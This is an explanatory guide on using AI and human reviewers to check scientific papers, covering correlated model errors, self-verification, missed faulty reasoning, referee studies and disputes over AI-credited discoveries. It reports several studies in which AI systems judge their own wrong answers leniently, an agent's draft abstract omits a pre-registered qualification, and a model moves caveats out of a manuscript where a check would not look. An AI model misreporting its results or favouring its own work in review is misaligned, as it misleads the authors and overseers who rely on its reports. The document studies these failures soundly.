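Reviewers with similar instructions tended to find similar errors. The highest correlation, 0.54, was between the single models with the short prompt and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public tool that also behaves like an ordinary referee. The single models and Claude Code correlated at 0.48 when both used the full prompt. The single-model results combine models from three developers and count an error as found if any of the three models found it, so these figures do not compare one model with another.

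Skepthical and Claude Code had the same operating instructions too, but their correlation was only 0.27. For citation errors and numerical errors, it was about 0.04. They still had the same result on most numerical errors. Skepthical found 80% of them and Claude Code found 91%, so by chance they would both find or both miss about 75%, and a correlation near zero means they did so about that often.

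Skepthical and Claude Code checked numbers in different ways, and only Skepthical opened the cited papers. Both used Claude Opus 4.7 as a component, so reviewers that share a model can still miss different errors. With a correlation of 0.04 between their misses, the two together would find about 60% of the citation errors, compared with 47% for Skepthical alone and 27% for Claude Code alone. An author who already has one review may gain more from a second reviewer that opens the cited papers than from another company's reviewer that reads the same text in the same way.

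There were only 45 errors of each of these two types, so the correlations for individual types are rough.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Reviews like these compare only a few models. Researchers have compared many more on multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to tell whether two models give the same wrong answer. Shared wrong answers matter for reviews because a reviewer that would have given the drafter's wrong answer is likely to approve it.

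Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. They used two public leaderboards, one with answers from 349 models and one with answers from 71. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

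Random choice is a low baseline for agreement because question writers include wrong options that look right, and those would attract people too. The agreement therefore shows that the models make similar mistakes, but not that their similar training causes them. It also doesn't measure how often two models get the same questions wrong, since it leaves out questions that only one of them missed.

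Choosing models from different developers lowered this agreement only a little. With other factors held constant, two models from the same company agreed 2 percentage points more often on HELM, and 7 points more often on Hugging Face, than two models from different companies. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

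They also tested using one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came to a similar conclusion with a different measure. They started from an existing statistic called error consistency:

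error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Agreement has to be corrected for chance because two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate agree on 82% of questions. In Song's first table, the reviewers agree on 100 of the 150 errors (67%), compared with 52% expected by chance. This gives an error consistency of 0.31, about the same as the correlation.

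Goel and colleagues changed the statistic to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its first choice. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

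Nine judging models also gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The correlation between similarity and score remained for all nine judges after Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy. They note that proving similarity causes the higher scores would require making models less similar without making them worse.

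These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and answering multiple-choice questions is different from reviewing a paper. The evidence on newer models is less uniform. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models decide whether AI agents' work met written requirements. GPT-5.4 was too strict on the coding tasks, often treating optional conditions as required. The mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. This overlap is low, but judges would share some mistakes even if they erred independently. If two such judges were each wrong in a quarter of cases, both would be wrong in 14% of the cases that at least one got wrong.

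*HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that check whether references are real and found moderate agreement between them. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B had similar detection rates but disagreed on many individual references. Models with a similar tendency to reject references generally agreed more with each other, so adding another model with the same tendency provided little independent evidence.

Together, the results favor a second model that is capable and behaves noticeably differently from the first. A model's developer is a poor guide to how capable it is or how much it differs from the first model.

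### When the drafter made the mistake itself

Song's planted errors are weak evidence about whether a reviewer misses the same errors as the drafter. Claude inserted them on purpose, so it probably understood why each was wrong. Such a test would rarely include errors that Claude does not recognize as errors, yet a different reviewer should help most with those.

In a better test, each model reviews mistakes that it and other models made naturally while drafting. Some reviewers approve almost everything, and some drafters make mistakes that are hard for anyone to spot, so the comparison has to account for both. If a model approves its own mistakes more often than these two factors predict, it probably has the same weakness when reviewing as when drafting, or it favors its own work.

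*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged the wrong answers of all six in a new conversation, without being told which model had given the answer. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of the others. After adjustment for how lenient each model was and how hard each mistake was to spot, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own wrong answers. A model that accepted half of another model's wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own at the lower figure and 90% at the higher one.

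The models could have recognized and favored their own wording, but another result points to a shared weakness. Jin and colleagues gave the model the question and image again in a new conversation, without the earlier answer. In 79% of the cases where the first answer had been wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. The model misread the image in the same way even without an earlier answer to recognize or favor.

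A larger study found the same tendency in text. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, used 37 open models and nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. They calculated what they call verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers that a reviewer accepts are correct, the gain from review is 15 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when another model in the same family checked them, and largest when the reviewer came from a different family. It was smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in their family.

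Lu and colleagues suggest that the gain from self-checking may be small partly because models often check their work while answering, which leaves less for a separate check to find. Qwen3 does this in 96% of its outputs and DeepSeek in 73%. This does not explain why a model accepts its own remaining mistakes more readily than mistakes from other sources.

Song looked for the same advantage in ReaLMistake, a public dataset that includes mistakes GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B made in their own responses. Song compared two checks by the model that wrote the response with one check by that model and one by Claude 3 Opus. Over 649 responses with errors, the mixed pair detected only 0.5 percentage points more (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2). Replacing the second same-model check with Claude's raised both detection and false alarms for GPT-4's responses and lowered both for Llama's, so Claude may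 simply have been more likely to flag a response than GPT-4 and less likely than Llama. These checks date from early 2024, and the two same-model checks used different prompts, which may have made them less alike than two ordinary reviews.

The studies therefore disagree on how much a different model helps with natural mistakes, and none tested scientific interpretations. Jin and colleagues have the most direct evidence for shared blind spots, but they used small models on an image-reading task. It remains unclear whether a current model that misinterprets "control" while drafting will repeat the error while reviewing. Schwartz's impression that three companies' models all mishandled the same step in a calculation suggests that changing developers might not help.

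A shared blind spot also limits how many errors repeated reviews can find. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) develops a theory of this limit. Suppose a reviewer can never see 20% of a drafter's errors, and in each review finds half of the remaining errors it can see. The reviewer will have found 40% of all the errors after one review, 60% after two and 70% after three, but will never find more than 80%. The real ceiling is unknown. The paper cites Tsui's 64.5% as the share of a model's own errors that remain after self-checking, but that figure is a relative gap in accuracy, and most of the errors used to calculate it were not the model's own.

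### Giving the second reviewer a different task

If a model repeats its mistakes when it solves the whole problem again, a narrower question may help. Jin and colleagues developed a three-step check along these lines:

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. If the two answers differ, it identifies something observable that would tell them apart.
2. **Measure.** A new session records that observation without seeing either answer.
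3. **Bind.** The model then decides which answer the recorded observation supports. The first answer stands only if the observation supports it.

All three steps used the same model, but the check lowered the share of wrong answers that the models accepted by an average of 14.6 percentage points, compared with the best alternative that judged without seeing the answer. In an earlier version of the test, the procedure overturned 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also 12% of the right ones.

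The same approach could work for the seedling paragraph, although Jin and colleagues tested it only on images. One explanation is that the extract protects the plants, and another is that wet leaves do. Comparing the extract group with the plain-water group can distinguish between them. An author could give a new session only the weights and a description of the groups, and ask how much heavier the extract seedlings were than those sprayed with water. The answer is less than 1%, and the session can calculate it without knowing which explanation the draft supports.

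The author still has to think of the second explanation. A model that overlooks the same things as the drafter may not suggest it, which is a good reason to ask a different model or a colleague for rival explanations before asking anyone to check the preferred one.

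## Checking that the conclusion follows from the results

The seedling paragraph's conclusion would be wrong even if the number were right and the citation supported it, because plain water worked almost as well as the extract. A reviewer could trace every number and citation without finding this error, because it is in the step from the results to the conclusion.

### Five errors that correct numbers can hide

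A reviewer can look for at least five kinds of error in that step. The examples are invented.

| Error | Example | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A correlation becomes a cause | Farms that buy the extract lose fewer plants in dry years, so the extract saves plants | Results from farms that received the extract at random |
| Nobody tested a rival explanation | Sprayed seedlings outgrew unsprayed ones, so the extract helped | A group sprayed with plain water |
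| A qualification disappears | "The extract raised weight by 18%", when it did so only in the warm half of the greenhouse | The result for each half |
| The most favorable estimate comes first | The abstract gives the pilot's 31% and leaves the main experiment's 18% for later | Every estimate of the effect, and which one the researchers planned to report |
| The finding outgrows the sample | Tomato seedlings gained weight in four weeks, so the extract protects crops | Data on other species and on harvests |

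In the fourth example, the abstract correctly says that the 31% comes from the pilot, so the figure would pass a tracing check, unlike one credited to the wrong run.

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) describes a paper's reasoning as a hierarchy in which methods produce results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support the main finding. A conclusion is sound only if its results are sound and together support it, and a finding depends on its conclusions in the same way. When a paper overclaims, each result may be correct, but the finding needs a further conclusion that the researchers never established.

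They argue that judging the methods takes outside knowledge, while judging the higher steps depends mainly on what is in the paper. The second claim is true only if the paper is complete, and the seedling paragraph was incomplete.

### Why there is often no answer key

Careful readers disagree about whether a missing caveat matters, or whether "shows" should be "suggests". These questions are harder to settle than whether a reported number matches its source.

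Dycke and Gurevych had a language model damage the reasoning in published AI papers, then asked three postgraduate researchers whether the edits had made the papers unsound. The researchers judged that 90% of the edits had done so. But on the edits that more than one of them judged, their agreement score was only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For a yes-or-no question, that means two people agree about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random answers. Some disagreements were about a single word, such as whether inserting "significant" had added a false statistical claim.

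People also disagree about what counts as evidence. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced CLAIM-BENCH, a test for which PhD students marked the claims in AI papers and the passages that support them. Other annotators repeated the work on 30 of the papers. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.66 on the claims and 0.30 on the evidence.

The detection rate for errors of inference depends on who decides what counts as an error. Precision does too, since one expert may accept an objection that another calls a false alarm.

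### Five studies whose numbers all reproduced

The autonomous-research system that Fujimura describes shows that successfully re-running a study is weak evidence for its conclusion. In five runs, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose its own research question, carried out the study and wrote a paper. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed each first draft and its records. It re-ran the study, checked that the agent's plans came before its results, searched for earlier work and wrote a numbered list of objections. The agent had two hours to respond.

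The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in all five drafts and gave every draft the top score for verifiability. It still asked for major revisions to four of them. Of its 40 objections, it rated one critical, 25 moderate and 14 minor.

The main objections were about interpretation. In a study of tree cover, a correction made no consistent difference, which was largely predictable because there was little to correct. In a study of temperature forecasts, much of the result followed from the mathematics of the forecast summaries. A study of Swiss crops used the same database as the ground truth and as the source of labels for auditing. In a study of small wetlands, the abstract opened with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that gave different results.

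The critical objection came in the last study, run 018. The agent was testing whether satellite embeddings help match wetlands with similar water regimes (patterns of flooding). These embeddings are lists of numbers that a model computes from a year of satellite observations of a place. Public data on terrain, surface water and drainage already help with the matching, so the question was how much the embeddings add.

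The agent had planned two kinds of null control. One shuffled the embeddings, which breaks the link between the numbers and the place they describe. The other changed the random seeds, the starting values for the random steps in a computation, to show how much the result varies by chance. If the embeddings carry useful information about wetlands, the real ones should change the result more than the controls do, but the controls changed it just as much.

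Before seeing any results, the agent had also written a rule for qualifying its claim. The draft's abstract did not apply the rule, and presented the improvement without mentioning that the controls gave reason to doubt it.

Nothing was wrong with the computation. The reviewer regenerated the paper and its list of claims byte for byte, and got identical predictions when it refitted the main model and six control models. The reviewer could object because it had the plan and the control results as well as the abstract. Anyone who asks for a review should include the original plan, especially any rule about how to report the result.

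After the review, the agent wrote that "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established". It adopted 29 of the 40 objections across the five runs and partly adopted the other 11. That doesn't show all 40 were right, because an agent that rejects nothing will also accept mistaken objections.

The reviewer did not review the final versions, so the revisions may have left some problems unfixed or introduced new ones. Two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, read the final papers without the records. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design, which rewriting an abstract cannot change.

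Fujimura acknowledges that re-running the agent's own code does not validate an interpretation. If the code contained an error, re-running it would reproduce the error. No human evaluated the five papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the article about its own reviews under Fujimura's direction.

### How a qualification gets lost

In run 018, the drafter had the controls but did not explain in the abstract what they meant. An ordinary instruction about where to put material can cause a similar omission. Kim (2026), in *Editorial routing shapes how computational results are qualified in AI-assisted scientific writing*, gave Claude models twelve simulations of how a porous material takes up water, run with different but reasonable settings. The results differed by a factor of about 80, and even the closest was less than half the experimental value.

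The manuscript reported only that closest simulation. The model had to add one sentence of at most 25 words naming the simulation's settings. In most versions of the task, it also had to write a note for the research group's repository. Kim counted how often the sentence included a numerical qualification, meaning a figure for the gap between the simulation and the experiment or for the spread among the twelve simulations. Each model did each version 30 times.

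| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the sentence and the note | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Also put the detailed comparison in the repository | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Put the comparison in the repository rather than the manuscript | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Second instruction, plus "Be accurate and complete" | 0 of 30 | 27 of 29 |
| Second instruction, plus a rule to keep qualifications with the value they affect | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

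Sonnet 5 left a brief qualification out of the manuscript in all 30 sessions, although the second instruction did not tell it to. In 29 of them it put the qualification in the repository instead, so someone who checked only whether the information existed somewhere in the project would have found nothing wrong.

Sonnet 5 did not seem to be reasoning about what readers could see. Telling it that the repository was public changed nothing, but it kept a qualification in 28 of 30 sentences when the comparison went into its own private notes. The instruction also affected Opus 5 more strongly on a second, invented dataset, in which six methods disagreed about the order of two materials. Opus 5 mentioned the disagreement in 16 of 30 sentences without the instruction and in none with it.

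When the models wrote up to 120 words, the effect was weaker, and every paragraph had some numerical qualification. But the number of Sonnet 5 paragraphs that described the spread among the simulations fell from 30 to 24 with the repository instruction, and was 23 after the rule was added. The rule is still worth giving to a drafter that writes short summaries. Kim did not test it on results that agree with each other, where it might produce needless warnings.

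Kim also had a separate Claude Opus 5 session classify 120 of the sentences. The session could not see the scoring code, the original classifications, or which model and instruction had produced each sentence. Its classifications matched the published ones for all 120, both on whether the sentence had a numerical qualification and on what the qualification described.

This makes it unlikely that a faulty scoring program produced the 0 of 30. But the session's task was fairly mechanical: checking whether a sentence contains a certain kind of number. It did not judge whether the qualification was adequate or whether the conclusion followed. By comparison, agreement was 0.20 among the researchers who had to judge soundness.

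The check also left out the first row of the table, so it confirmed the 0 of 30 in the second row but not the 30 of 30 in the first. Both readings were automated, and Kim notes that independent human validation has yet to be done.

### Conclusions that combine several results

A model can report each result faithfully and still leave out what the results mean together. In *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence*, Bouzinier and Etin (2026) used Claude models to turn two genetics papers into structured records of evidence, with claims tied to short passages in the paper. A human curator then checked each claim in the drafts.

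The curator approved one of the nine model-drafted records unchanged, approved three with minor flags, edited five and rejected none. Most edits changed a record's evidence classification or credibility rating, and the curator found no record that misrepresented its source.

The curator also added two records missing from the drafts. One was a paper's main claim, that a genetic risk score built from three component scores predicts heart disease better than any component alone. The other was a cited drug trial that supported the second paper's argument for a treatment. Bouzinier and Etin conclude that the drafts were most reliable for specific, directly stated claims and less reliable for conclusions that combine several pieces of evidence.

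Nine records from two papers are a tiny sample. The curator, one of the two authors, is an expert in genomic data rather than genetics. She or he worked with Claude Opus 4.8, which had drafted one of the two sets of records. The review covered whether the records matched the papers, not whether the science was right. Still, a curator who had checked only the nine drafted records would have missed both omissions.

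### Whether AI reviewers notice faulty reasoning

Dycke and Gurevych used their damaged papers to test AI reviewers. They had GPT-4o-mini turn 133 conference papers into 391 versions with faulty reasoning. Some edits turned a correlation into a cause, reversed cause and effect, or deleted the conditions on a claim. Others added an unsupported result to a conclusion, or weakened a result so that the conclusion no longer followed. In one paper, the edit added "an even greater improvement of 7%", which had not been observed, to a 5% gain in accuracy. Another 540 versions had only harmless changes, such as British spelling or tables moved to the end.

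Twelve AI reviewers read the originals and the edited versions. If a reviewer notices faulty reasoning, its reviews of the papers containing it should on average discuss soundness more, make fewer positive remarks and give lower scores. None of the twelve reacted significantly more to the faulty reasoning than to the harmless changes on any of these measures. The test was able to detect a reaction, since it clearly detected one from an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score.

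The reviewers may still have noticed some flaws. The test measured changes in whole reviews, and after a harmless edit, a review shared between 27% and 57% of its points with the original, depending on the reviewer. That much variation could hide an occasional correct objection.

The reviewers also used models from the generation of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, with instructions to write conference reviews. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the newer GPT-5.5 caught 67% of the planted false claims. The two studies differ too much in their errors, instructions and scoring for us to measure progress between them, but the newer result is a reason not to apply the 2025 finding to current models.

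CLAIM-BENCH tests an earlier step, finding the evidence for a claim. The best F1 among six models of the GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 generation was 59% for claims and 47% for evidence. Human annotators matched each other with an F1 of only 76% for claims and 66% for evidence, which is a fairer comparison for the models than a perfect score. GPT-4-Turbo had the best evidence score, but the annotators had marked only 34% of the passages it selected.

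In CLAIM-BENCH, asking models about one claim at a time found more of the evidence but also produced many doubtful links between distant parts of a paper. CLAIM-BENCH did not test whether the evidence was strong enough to support the claim, and a correct link does not show that it is. A reviewer should quote the evidence for each conclusion and explain why it is sufficient, so that the author can check the quote and the reasoning.

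### Interpreting the results before reading the draft

A reviewer who reads the draft first is likely to focus on what it discusses and may miss what it leaves out, such as the qualifications missing in Kim's study and the records missing from the genetics drafts. Starting with the results lets the reviewer see that material first and form an interpretation before the draft can influence it. The following procedure uses this idea, but it has not been tested as a whole on scientific interpretations.

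1. Open a fresh session. Provide the research question, the design, the original plan and all the results, including controls and pilot runs, but not the draft.
2. Ask for the main conclusion in two or three sentences. Also ask which cases it covers, what else could explain the results, and which other results change how a reader should understand the main one.
3. Save the answer, then show the reviewer the draft. Ask for every difference in cause, scope, certainty, emphasis and omitted results.
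4. For each important difference, ask for an observation that would come out one way if the draft is right and another way if the reviewer is right.
5. Look for that observation in the records. If it isn't there, either collect it or limit the draft to what both interpretations allow.

For the seedlings, the reviewer might write, "Spraying raised the weight of tomato seedlings that were short of water by 17–18%, with or without the extract." The draft attributes the gain to the extract, but the reviewer's conclusion is correct because seedlings sprayed with plain water gained about as much.

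The experiment can't show that spraying protects seedlings from drought, because every seedling got too little water. Spraying may instead make seedlings heavier in any conditions. The laboratory could tell these explanations apart by measuring the effect of spraying on well-watered seedlings, which it hasn't done. If they also gain about 17%, the experiment gives no reason to speak of protection from drought. Until the laboratory runs that test, the draft can say only that sprayed seedlings weighed more than unsprayed ones when water was short.

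If the two interpretations differ, either the draft or the reviewer may have misread the results, so the fourth step calls for an observation instead of a verdict. If they agree, the drafter and reviewer may share a blind spot, so a different model or a colleague is a better reviewer than the model that wrote the draft. An expert is needed to judge whether a difference matters to the field.

The author should also have the revised sentences checked against the records, which Fujimura's system does not do. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how a revision can satisfy a criticism without fixing the reasoning. The researchers measured patterns that distinguish AI-written papers from human ones, such as tables that no other section mentions, and had models revise the papers to remove these patterns. One model that had been told about the patterns filled a conclusion with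 references to three sections, three tables and two figures, but most of the references supported no particular claim.

In another version, a second model compared each change with the original manuscript, the experiment outputs and the code, and reversed unsupported changes. The revised conclusion then cited one additional source, the table that supported its claim of robustness, and stated what the table showed. Without this review, 23% of the revision rounds failed checks meant to preserve content such as reported numbers and citations, compared with none under the full procedure. The patterns are signs of AI authorship and do not measure whether a conclusion is correct, but an author who revises a conclusion after a review faces the same risk of making unsupported changes.

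## What human experts add

An expert who judges a disputed interpretation can also try to refute it in a human red-team pass. A red-team reader works for the author before submission, concentrates on one or two claims, can open the run records, and returns objections instead of a recommendation about publication. For the seedling paper, a red-team reader would ask how much tomato seedlings grow when someone sprays them with plain water. A journal referee, by contrast, advises an editor on whether a whole manuscript is new, important and clear enough to publish, and usually sees only the manuscript.

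### How many planted errors referees find

Experts miss most planted errors when they review in the ordinary way. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned a report. On average, these reviewers mentioned two of the eight. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

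Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) repeated the exercise with 607 BMJ reviewers in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* Each reviewer received up to three papers, each with nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers had short training after the first paper, but it had little effect.

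In a third study, *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a manuscript about a fictitious drug trial, put ten major errors in it, and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied found about a third of these errors. Of those reviewers, 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, the kind of error that matters most when checking interpretations.

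The best AI reviewers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found at least 70% of the planted errors, but this doesn't show that they are two or three times as good as people, because the medical trials planted flaws in design and reasoning, while that benchmark left out missing controls and doubtful interpretations. The trials may also understate what the referees noticed, since a referee who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight others. The referees had neither the run records nor an instruction to refute a single claim, so a red-team pass might do better. Still, an author can't assume that an interpretation is sound because an expert raised no objection. Even two referees who each found 29% of the errors would together find only about half if their misses were unrelated.

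### How far human and AI reviews overlap

*Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's comments on 3,096 papers from Nature-family journals and 1,709 from the machine-learning conference ICLR with those of the human referees. For the Nature-family papers, the overlap between GPT-4 and one human referee was 31%, about the same as the 29% between two human referees. For the ICLR papers, the figures were 39% and 35%.

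A referee's points appeared in GPT-4's review about as often as in another referee's, and most points appeared in only one of the reviews being compared. Comments on the implications of the research were about seven times as common in GPT-4's reviews as in people's, but comments on its novelty were only about a tenth as common. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the study matched comments without establishing which of them were right.

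*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes a more recent comparison, based on opinions. In this AAAI trial, every main-track submission received an AI review, labeled as such, alongside the human ones. Authors and committee members who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews for technical accuracy. Authors can judge whether a comment on their paper is accurate, but they are poorly placed to notice errors that both the AI and human reviewers missed.

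### What people noticed after the models had finished

People who have already worked on a question can recognize a poor answer to it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. The authors knew what a good answer would involve, and the agents could not look it up because the papers were unpublished. But the study covered only two papers, and researchers who have answered a question in their own way may be hard to please.

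The paper by Heidari and Mohseni has an unusually detailed record of who contributed what. Heidari wrote the first draft without AI, then had Claude criticize the argument throughout and ChatGPT review the complete sixth revision. Claude identified four of the main objections that the paper answers. Colleagues at a lunch seminar then asked questions that prompted another objection, that scientists have always lost some understanding to their tools and AI is no different. Their questions also led to a note that the paper assumes AI is competent, not that it shares human values. Mohseni, a philosopher of science, read the eighth revision, joined as coauthor and outlined a new section.

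Neither AI reviewer's comments had led to those additions, although both reviewers had read the argument. The human readers had the advantage of a later and better version, and the evidence comes from one theoretical paper, whose self-reported history Claude drafted from its session records. Still, the case suggests that authors should keep looking for human readers after AI reviewers stop producing useful objections.

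Experts can also supply evidence and qualifications that a draft lacks. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 climate scientists turned drafts by Google's Gemini into a report on the stability of a major system of Atlantic currents. The scientists kept most of the AI's text but expanded the sections from 3,475 words to 8,269 and the references from 26 to 79. By the researchers' measure, 58.3% of the final report came from the scientists. Gemini sometimes had trouble combining quantitative results and identifying caveats, and it changed its position too easily when challenged. The study's co-authors included the scientists and employees of Google DeepMind, and no group wrote the same report without AI for comparison.

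Sometimes a reviewer needs information from another laboratory. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to the Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* Both accounts can be true, since Claude could have helped with a discovery after receiving the group's findings, but the group's account changes how much of the discovery a reader would credit to Claude. To settle that question, a reviewer would have to compare what the group knew, and when, with what Claude received, because repeating the enzyme experiments would not answer it.

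### What Lean checked in the Navier–Stokes proof, and what it could not

The division of work between machines and people is clearer in a dispute over a mathematical proof, because software checked the logic step by step. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. OpenAI announced on September 8, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model had proved that a blowup can occur if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents took 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can check, and verifying it.

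Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. People still have to confirm that this statement is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains.

Charles Fefferman's official description of the Navier-Stokes problem for the Clay Institute offers four versions, A to D, and version C allows an outside force. OpenAI claimed C and D. Fefferman told Quanta he was thrilled the problem was solved. But Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts have in mind a fluid with no outside force. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that the Clay problem is settled but the most important problem is not. Nine days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method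 cannot work without the force.

The claim that OpenAI resolved the Clay problem therefore has expert support. The proof does not establish the broader claim that a fluid can blow up by itself, just as four weeks of results from tomato seedlings do not establish "protects crops". A logic checker cannot determine which claim a reader will take from the headline.

A second dispute was about the written paper. On October 6, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study showing that the Lean verification does not correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a real solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has not verified the argument that mathematicians read in the paper.

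The paper is also hard to follow. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, a leading expert on the problem, called the 166-page paper "a bit of a Frankenstein" in Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. He and Diego Córdoba had developed the strategy of using an outside force, and Quanta reports that OpenAI's result relied heavily on their work.

The most bitter dispute was about credit. On the evening before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released results on related equations. He had produced them with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in a personal capacity, and with help from both companies' models. Buckmaster said OpenAI's approach sounded suspiciously like theirs, according to Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough*. He asked whether OpenAI's model had access to their sessions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. By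 his account, OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer when he asked about training. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data.

OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it considers this unlikely and notes that the proofs differ significantly. It acknowledges that it began its effort after hearing a rumor about the pair's progress, and it recognizes their priority on one of the related problems. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher whom Buckmaster named, called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory".

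Neither Lean nor an expert who has only the proof can settle any of this. But the experts knew that few others were pursuing the route through an outside force, so its appearance raised questions. Answering them would require training and access records that only OpenAI holds.

In a 79-page paper posted on November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster claim a blowup without any outside force, which would answer the question most experts care about. Nobody outside the team had checked the paper when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

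Alpöge also posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with Claude. He conceded that his summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". One of the two Hindustan Times articles reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof, while the other reports that no outsider had said they had confirmed that the Lean statement matches the actual hypothesis. These may be two different checks, so an author who reports that experts verified a result should say what they verified.

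### Reading the AI's interpretation first

An expert who begins with a fluent AI interpretation may follow it even when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler case in *Automation bias in mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to standard categories of cancer risk, and showed them a category for each one that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggested category was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main test.

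| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. Choosing a category for an image is a narrower task than interpreting a study, and the experiment did not test whether participants would do better if they recorded their own answers before seeing the suggestion.

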